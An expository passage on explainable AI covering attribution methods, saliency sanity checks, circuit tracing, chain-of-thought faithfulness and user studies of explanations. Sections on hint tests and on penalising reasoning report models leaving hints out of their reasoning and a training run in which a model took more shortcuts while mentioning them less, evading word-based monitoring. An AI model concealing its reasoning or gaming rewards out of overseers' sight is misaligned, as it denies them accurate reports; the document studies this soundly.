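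Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In the LIME example, the shares are −15 and −10 when all four runs count equally, and they move towards −20 and −15 as the weights fall more quickly with distance, until only the closest copies count. Wachter and colleagues compare this problem to a driver asking which way is north. Pointing is a good answer for a short trip, but the road may double back, and a driver with a long way to go should head for the motorway instead. In their own example, two local approximations centred on the same point had opposite slopes because they covered ranges of different widths. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, similarly emphasises the baseline, the reference input that stands for a feature's absence. A lender that compared applicants with typical approved borrowers instead of average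 applicants would get different shares from the same model.

Explanations can also differ between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares such models and finds that their attributions can disagree, depending on the family of model. A lender could therefore replace a neural network with a set of decision trees, make the same decisions as before, and have to give some applicants different reasons for them.

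This helps someone choose a method, because the choice depends largely on which question they want answered, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives a list of shares without being told the method or the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the term "instability" only when the same method with the same settings gives different results from one run to the next.

### Explanations that survive when the model does not

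Even if several methods agreed, they might all be describing something other than the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this possibility on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's output.

Researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. An explanation of what the network had learned should have changed completely. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, however much of the network the researchers randomized. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so those methods passed the test.

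After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, the Integrated Gradients map of a bird photograph still showed a recognisable bird, although the signs of its pixel values no longer matched those in the original map. A person looking at it could easily have thought the explanation was still good.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on the result. These networks could learn the labels only by memorising them, and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. The researchers also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using a trained model, and found them very similar. People had taken the maps for explanations partly because they highlighted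 the object, which is where a person would look.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomization tests depend on the task. On new tasks, where images contained several objects but only one determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. The original failures still show that a convincing map can be unrelated to what a network has learned. But a method that fails on one task may work on another, and passing shows only that the map depends on the model, not that the map is correct.

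The same problem has since turned up beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparent responses to human emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The paper collects cases in which newer methods, including some that study a network's internal workings, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It also includes a small demonstration with 300 sentences from film reviews, in which a simple classifier trained on a randomized language model's internal values predicted whether a review was positive with better than chance accuracy, although the language model had learned nothing.

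The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical inference about the network, reporting its uncertainty and testing it against alternatives. A simple first step is to run the same analysis on trained and randomized versions of a network and compare the results, which removes some false discoveries. But the paper treats this as a minimum requirement, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, and a random control cannot help researchers choose between them. It therefore also recommends checking whether the evidence could single out one explanation at all.

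### What an attribution cannot establish

Mathematics also limits what people can infer from an explanation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's share depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

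Suppose a lender's model uses only income, the applicant scores 35, and the average score is 60. Completeness then forces income's attribution to be −25, whatever the model does at other incomes. A small pay rise might increase the applicant's score in one model and reduce it in another. As long as the average stays at 60, both models give the same attribution, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a small pay rise would help. Linearity extends this construction to models with more inputs.

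Bilodeau and colleagues express this in terms of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a person uses the attribution to decide whether the model has some property, for example that its score rises with income. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly detecting the property in any model that has it, and specificity is the lowest probability of correctly ruling it out in any model that lacks it. They prove that

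specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin without looking at the attribution.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the applicant is asking about. Second, the family of possible models includes functions made of straight pieces that can bend as required. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not. The theorem also would not apply if the applicant already knew that the score always rises with income.

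A worst-case result might not matter much in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at showing whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images all the methods were close to chance. The researchers advised deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. The developer did this on a small scale by entering an average debt and getting a score of 50.

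In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues extend the limits to other methods, including counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model would do in other cases more than the output alone does. Shapley values are uninformative in this sense if, for all people know, the model could be an arbitrarily deep decision tree. They become informative if the depth has a known limit. A gradient is informative about a linear model but not about one that is linear except for tiny wiggles, because the wiggles can make the gradient point in any direction.

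Under the same conditions, an ordinary counterfactual is true only of the exact case it describes. A sufficiently irregular model could approve the applicant with an average debt and refuse the same person with a slightly smaller debt. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest possible also rules out any smaller change that would have reversed the decision, but the usual search methods don't provide that guarantee.

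These proofs cover data in tables, and a real lender's model may be much more regular than the ones they allow for. But someone has to establish that separately, because the explanation alone can't. Günther and colleagues conjecture that useful explanations of this kind are available for every case only when the model is already simple, which is close to Rudin's argument for using inherently interpretable models. They suggest supplementing explanations with information about how stable the model is. Wachter and colleagues had proposed a contractual alternative, in which the lender promises to approve applicants who meet the terms of their counterfactual within a set period, so an applicant could pay down the debt without knowing how irregular the model is.

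## Explanations of large language models

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike the lender's scoring network, it can also generate text about its own answers, so people can ask it to explain them. This takes seconds and requires no access to the weights. Researchers who have the weights can instead study the model's internal calculations. The two methods sometimes give conflicting explanations of the same answer.

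A model can write out visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, before it answers, or give a self-explanation afterwards, when someone asks how it arrived at the answer. Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so visible reasoning can affect the answer, much as working on paper helps a person with long division. A self-explanation is written too late to affect the answer it describes.

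### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had reached that answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach.

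To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths, neither of which carried a 1. One path estimated the rough size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave something near 92. The other found only the last digit, 5, by adding 6 and 9. The model had memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so combining the two results gives 95.

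Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer within the conversation and found the same parallel paths as for the bare sum, which suggests that the model did not switch to the school method in conversation.

They attribute the mismatch between the model's calculation and its explanation to how the model learned. Training adjusted the weights until they gave the right sums, using whatever method worked. The model separately learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying. Training did not require the explanation to match the calculation.

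The self-explanation was a good justification, since anyone could follow the steps and confirm that the sum is 95. Its only error was about how the model had reached the answer. A sound justification may be all that anyone needs for arithmetic, but a refused loan applicant may need to know what actually counted against them, and a reasonable argument for refusing the loan is not evidence of that.

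### How circuit tracing works

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method behind this finding. It addresses a basic obstacle, which is that a single neuron (one of the units in the network) typically responds to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. The method has five steps:

1. Learn a set of features. Researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's neurons using a different set of units, called features. Few features are active at once, and many of them correspond to something a person can name. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
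2. Label the features. The researchers read passages of text that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "Texas" or "ends in a 9".
3. Build a replacement model. They put the features in place of the neurons. Since the imitation is imperfect, they add an error term wherever the replacement and the original differ on the prompt. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, without trying to explain them.
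4. Draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Each point on the graph is an active feature, and each line is the effect of one feature on another. The researchers remove whatever contributes little and group related features by hand.
5. Intervene in the original model. They suppress a group of features, or swap it for another, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "Austin" when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A more direct route operated alongside this one. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento".

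A self-explanation could not provide the evidence that the intervention does. A model asked for its reasoning would very likely write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, but a model that had only memorised the whole sentence could write the same thing.

Tracing can also reveal connections that researchers would not think to look for. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

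### What a trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement of how often they learned something, not an accuracy rate, and it does not mean that the rest of the model's behaviour cannot be explained. Their published examples come from the successful cases, and they say that even in these they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

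Some of the gaps in the graph are easy to locate. People cannot interpret the error terms, and the graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why the model connected one word with another. A trace that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were often active before it began the second line, which suggests that the model planned the rhyme. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they studied. In the other poems, they could not tell whether the model had improvised or had planned words for which the transcoder had no features.

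A more serious problem is that the graph describes the replacement model rather than the original. Like the simple substitutes that LIME fits to a scoring network, the replacement could reach the same output through different steps. For example, if the replacement went straight from Dallas to Austin while the original went through Texas, the graph would omit a real step. Interventions reduce this risk without removing it. The technique holds part of the model at fixed values while researchers change a feature, so some of the predicted effects follow automatically and are not evidence that the graph is correct. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's final output as the most important evidence.

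In one of their cases, the trace agreed with the model's own explanation. The researchers described a patient 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to look for. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system. So a self-explanation can be right about the main step. The trace also showed that the pregnancy contributed most to the diagnosis, followed by the blood pressure.

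### Whether visible reasoning mentions a hint

Suppose the lender has a language model assess applications, and a clerk adds a note to one application saying that the manager would refuse it. The model approves the application without the note and refuses it with the note, but its visible reasoning for the refusal discusses only the applicant's debt. The reasoning has therefore left out something that changed the decision. Anyone who can use the model can run this kind of test, because the tester adds the influence and knows it is there.

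Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. They biased models towards particular answers by adding features to the prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models often followed the bias without mentioning it in their reasoning.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including suggestions from the user, visual patterns and answers in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that included it, so length and apparent care do not show that the reasoning is complete.

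Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. The model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

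How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged users' suggestions 53.9% of the time, but consistency hints, which refer to an answer the model supposedly gave earlier, only 35.5% of the time. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones. Someone who tested only harmful hints would have thought the model's reasoning was almost completely faithful.

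These percentages depend on how researchers define acknowledgment. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was a user's suggestion, some pairs of methods agreed barely more often than chance. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, though the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is probably too wide to be explained by the choice of method.

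Reasoning models usually write their reasoning separately from the final answer, and the two texts can also differ in what they disclose. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword count that found the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. The title suggests that models knowingly hold something back, which a keyword count can't establish. A longer text has more chances to include a keyword, and a model can mention a hint without relying on it. Whatever explains the difference, a loan applicant who receives only the final answer is less likely to see the hint mentioned.

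### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to treating every omission from a model's chain of thought as unfaithfulness. A model computes across many units at once, so any account in sentences has to leave out most of the computation. They argue that an account that omits a hint may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes.

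They first reproduced the usual finding. With three small language models and three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then ran other tests on the texts that had failed. One test replaced the entire reasoning with three dots, and a text passed if the answer changed, since this showed that the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. More than 20% of the texts passed in many settings, and 60% did in one. Another test made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. Among the texts from one model that this test could evaluate, at least half contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

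They also found that reasoning could transmit a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. In the lender's case, the manager's opinion might lead the model to write a harsher paragraph about debt, which might then lead to the refusal. The reasoning would be faithful in the sense that the debt paragraph affected the decision, but the applicant would still misunderstand why they were refused and might pay off the debt for nothing.

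Zaman and Srivastava also measured what happens when a model gets several attempts. Suppose it produces *n* answers that follow the hint, and *c* of them mention it. The chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one mention is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For the hint that a Stanford professor favoured some answer, Google's small Gemma model came close to 0.9 with 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or visual patterns, extra attempts made little difference.

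Zaman and Srivastava read the rising curve as evidence of incompleteness, since a model that never connected the hint with its answer would not start mentioning it on the tenth attempt. That is reasonable, but the figure of 0.9 is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its answers would almost reach it after 16 attempts, and most people read one answer. The argument also doesn't help much with the metadata and visual patterns, which the models hardly ever mentioned. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing mention does not by itself prove that visible reasoning is unfaithful, and they do not claim that all of it is faithful.

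The dispute is partly about what people want to learn from the written reasoning. Researchers who want to know whether the written steps affected the answer have reason to prefer tests that delete or corrupt those steps. Lanham and colleagues, whom Young cites, had earlier cut Claude models' reasoning short and inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. An applicant or auditor who wants to know whether the reasoning discloses the manager's note needs the hint test.

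### Penalising what a model writes

If a model's reasoning shows that it plans to cheat, a developer might be tempted to penalise such passages in training. The model could then reduce the penalty either by cheating less or by mentioning it less.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meant for the model's solutions, accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

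If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that assigned the penalty could not see the reasoning. In that run, the amount the model wrote about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that penalising the text caused the change. The experiment was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. By the end of the first run, the model still mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was less informative but still useful. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

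Young describes a related result from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. When training increased a model's use of hints that earned it a higher score, the model mentioned the hints in less than 2% of cases. A model can therefore omit such information even when training does not penalize its reasoning. It may be enough that training rewards the answer but not an account of how the model reached it.

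Baker and colleagues, also cited by Young, argued that a model's visible reasoning can remain highly informative for monitoring even when it does not mirror the internal calculation. A developer who reads a plan to cheat has learned something important, even if the plan is incomplete. But the absence of such a plan is not evidence that the model did not cheat.

### Work on internals in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning. As models do more of their work without writing it out, studying their internals becomes more valuable.

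Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups outside the company that developed the attribution graph method have built their own versions of it. One free software library supports open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with between one and four billion parameters.

Researchers have also developed quicker methods that do not trace a whole route. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation, such as "Texas" in the question about Dallas. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that shows how small changes in one set of values affect another. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a large body of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their version sorts the model's internal states into clusters, calculates a separate table for each,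 and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests it recovered intermediate steps more reliably than the original. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The lens can show that a concept was present, but researchers have to intervene in the model's calculation to show that the answer depended on it.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which includes circuit tracing, once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks into parts that people could understand, but that ambition has receded. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*,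 writes that the team's main focus had been fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

These announcements partly reflect a change in priorities. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved, and a concern that their written reasoning will reveal less in future. The team wants to inspect models' internal states directly for problems that don't appear in the text. This is narrower than explaining a whole model, and a tool can do it well without accounting for most of what the model does. Still, two of the leading groups no longer make a complete explanation their main goal, and people choosing a language model today should not expect one.

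### Readable text is neither transparency nor proof

| Explanation | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | A reason for the answer that people can check on its merits | It may describe a method the model did not use |
| Visible reasoning | Steps that may have contributed to the answer, and sometimes warning signs | It can leave out an influence, and training can change the text without improving the behaviour |
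| Circuit tracing | Some internal steps that alter the answer when researchers alter them | It covers part of the process and relies on a substitute that may take another route |

A language model produces its written reasoning in the same way that it produces its answer. Because the reasoning reads like a person thinking aloud, it is easy to mistake for a view of the model's internal workings. People can judge its readability from the text alone, but to judge its faithfulness they have to compare the text with something else, such as what the model does when they remove the manager's note, delete a paragraph of reasoning or suppress a feature.

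Transparency is a separate matter because it depends on what an organisation discloses. A lender could show every applicant the model's full reasoning but keep secret the instructions it had given the model, the data behind it and the results of any tests. If those instructions told the model to be wary of seasonal workers, the applicant would read the reasoning without knowing this, like someone who reads a model's answer without knowing that the model was given a hint. Disclosing the instructions would help the applicant in a way that a more fluent explanation would not.

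For some tasks, developers can arrange for the written steps to produce the answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program, which ordinary software then runs. The lender could have the model extract an applicant's income, debts and missed payments from documents, and let the five-line rule list make the decision. The applicant could then check the figures and see how the rules led to the decision. How the model chose the figures would remain unexplained, but the applicant could recognise and dispute a wrong one. The method does not work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into a program, which include much of what people ask language models.

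## How disclosure and explanations affect people who use AI

AI advice usually improves people's decisions, but explaining the advice adds little on average. Researchers test this by giving groups of people the same advice, varying what else each group sees, and comparing what they understand, trust and decide. An explanation's technical quality does not by itself determine how it affects people, because they can overlook a faithful explanation and find an unfaithful one very convincing.

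### Guessing the price of an apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people online to estimate the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help. One version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used six additional features, such as distance from the subway. Some people saw these numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. Both groups received the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from seeing the model.

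People who saw the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw all eight features and their weights guessed worse than people who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model's prices did not make people better at using it. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people it was helping, so they would have done better to copy its prices. They followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although in the first experiment they said they were slightly more confident in the visible model.

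To test whether people notice a model's mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's predicted price, although few buyers would pay that much for them. People who could see the model stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not. Three more experiments tested possible reasons for this.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of seeing the model on correcting its mistake |
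|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Harder to correct |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US norm | Harder to correct |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own price before meeting the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about odd layouts | Harder without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction and could still see that guess when they set their own price. Those who knew how the model worked guessed accurately, so the number they saw was much too high. The others wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a better starting point.

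The other suggested cause is information overload, since people busy with the model's numbers may not notice that an apartment is odd. The fourth experiment supports this. It dropped the guessing step, but seeing the model still made its mistake harder to correct unless a warning pointed out the apartment's odd layout. Anchoring on an earlier guess therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers knew what sort of apartment to invent because they had found the flaw by reading the model's weights. Seeing a model can evidently help people who have the time and a reason to look for errors, even if it distracts people who have a dozen apartments to price.

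The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the model's:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model predict $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway toward the prediction, which gives the model a weight of one half. On average, participants gave about the same weight to the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Relabelling the hidden model as a human expert made no clear difference either.

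### Better decisions or more agreement

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that makes people agree more often with such an AI will improve their accuracy, though the AI alone would still be more accurate.

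They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people in each group passed the screening. On beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted reached 88%. So people working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. The other two tasks gave the same result.

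For beer reviews and law questions, the averages were similar because explaining the AI's choice tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes. Better explanations did not solve the problem. On the review tasks, passages a researcher picked by hand worked no better than automatic highlights. For the law questions, the researchers wrote a logical argument for every option they might have to explain, so people often read a well-made case for a wrong answer.

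Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. People given AI advice with explanations scored on average 0.52 standard deviations higher than people working alone. A standard deviation measures how much individual scores typically vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explained advice would do better than about 70% of people working alone. But people given explained advice scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people given the same advice without an explanation. On the same assumption, the average person with explained advice would do better than about 54% of those given unexplained advice.

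Even 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but only 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with the lowest. The type of explanation made no significant difference, with effects of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. However, Haag counted only immediate accuracy. Counterfactuals are supposed to help refused applicants do better next time, and these studies did not measure whether they do.

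### Explanations written by language models

Language models explain themselves in fluent sentences, which people may find more persuasive than a list of weights. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked five groups of 25 high school graduates to judge which of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry were correct. Half the answers were wrong.

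| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| The model's full visible reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. But in their data, people who read the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and only the two-sided version clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the drop from 54% to 47% amounts to about seven judgments and could easily be chance.

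The best format also depends on how often the AI is right. In this study, 60% of people's judgments were correct with either full reasoning or two-sided arguments. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people kept accepting answers at the same rates, about 72% of judgments would be correct with full reasoning and about 66% with two-sided arguments. Accepting every answer would then do better than either, with 90% correct.

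People were poor judges of which explanations were informative about the model. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the model's own reasoning in 57% of cases. When they found that reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong.

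Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in a model's written reasoning. Each of 800 people read one moral judgment, with reasoning, about a situation described by a picture and a short text. The researchers left the reasoning intact, removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. When asked directly whether there was an error, 69% of those shown a contradiction noticed it, compared with 66% for invented details and only 39% for omissions. Some of that 39% probably guessed, since 15.5% of those shown intact reasoning also reported an error. Omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that real models had written. So if a language model's reasoning for refusing a loan leaves out the manager's note, the applicant is unlikely to notice the omission.

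A confident tone made people less likely to detect errors but hardly changed how much they said they trusted the system. Their reported trust correlated strongly (0.82) with whether they agreed with the verdict. Asking people whether they trust an explanation is therefore a poor way to find out whether they have checked it.

In a field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, either alone, with an AI's recommendations, or with recommendations and written reasons. Those with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it advised rejection. Lane and colleagues conclude that the written reasons increased reliance on the AI instead of strengthening human judgment, but the 19-point figure covers AI help in general and does not isolate the effect of the reasons. In an earlier version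 of the work, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's subjective grounds for rejection moved closer to its view, particularly when it gave no reasons.

### When explanations have helped

Explanations seem most useful when they help people check the answer. Fok and Weld (2024), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that explanations rarely make a person and an AI more accurate together than either is alone. They suggested that this is because explanations rarely help people verify the answer. Readers who don't know the subject can verify little of an argument for an answer, but if the AI gives a source, they can consult it outside the model.

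In an experiment with general knowledge questions, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations and sources affect people's reliance on AI answers. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers, presumably by giving readers a reason to doubt the explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes similar findings from earlier research, in which causal explanations helped people recognise an unreliable AI, and a conflict between visual and written explanations made them more likely to question its decision.

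What people already know can matter more than the explanation they get. When Palod and colleagues' participants said they knew the solution to a problem, they judged an answer without an explanation correctly 80% of the time, and no explanation improved on that. Participants who could not solve the problem judged correctly 47% of the time without an explanation and 59% of the time with the best one. The gap between the two subgroups is large, though the subgroups are small.

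Other forms of help don't involve explaining the model. The warning about odd layouts improved people's price estimates whether or not they could see the model, and asking for their own estimate first may have made them examine the apartment more closely. Stating the AI's confidence can also help. Cau and Spano compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole model in tasks about loan approval and job candidates, and the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor in both.

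If a lender uses a language model to extract an applicant's income from bank statements, a clerk could check the figure in seconds with a link to the line that contains it, but not with a well-written paragraph about the model's reasoning.

### Trust in a decision about oneself

An applicant or a student usually receives a result, which may disappoint them, rather than advice they can accept or reject. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 people in an online course who graded one another's essays. Software adjusted the grades to account for harsh or lenient graders. The learners had also graded their own essays, which showed what grades they expected. They then received different amounts of information and answered questions that measured their trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

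| Information given | Trust after a disappointing grade | Trust after about the expected grade |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the software adjusts grades | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of this, plus the original grades and adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners disappeared when they received a short explanation of the procedure, but returned when they received more detail. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused people or drew their attention back to the bad result. Each group had only about 17 people, so the study is weak evidence that a middle amount of information is best. The short explanation also told learners that the software corrected for bias, so it reassured them as well as informing them.

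Higher trust is not necessarily a good outcome. Kizilcec measured whether people felt the grading was fair and accurate, not whether it was. A lender could use the same technique to calm an applicant it had wrongly refused.

*From Opacity to Transparency* covers both interviewees and evaluators in an AI-scored interview. Transparency brought interviewees' stress closer to what they felt with a human evaluator. But evaluators who saw the AI's scores still anchored on them and discounted their own judgment, even though the scores did not distinguish honest behaviour from deception.

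### Admitting that AI was involved

People can also disclose that they used AI without revealing anything about how it works. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that this disclosure lowered trust in the person who used AI, across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

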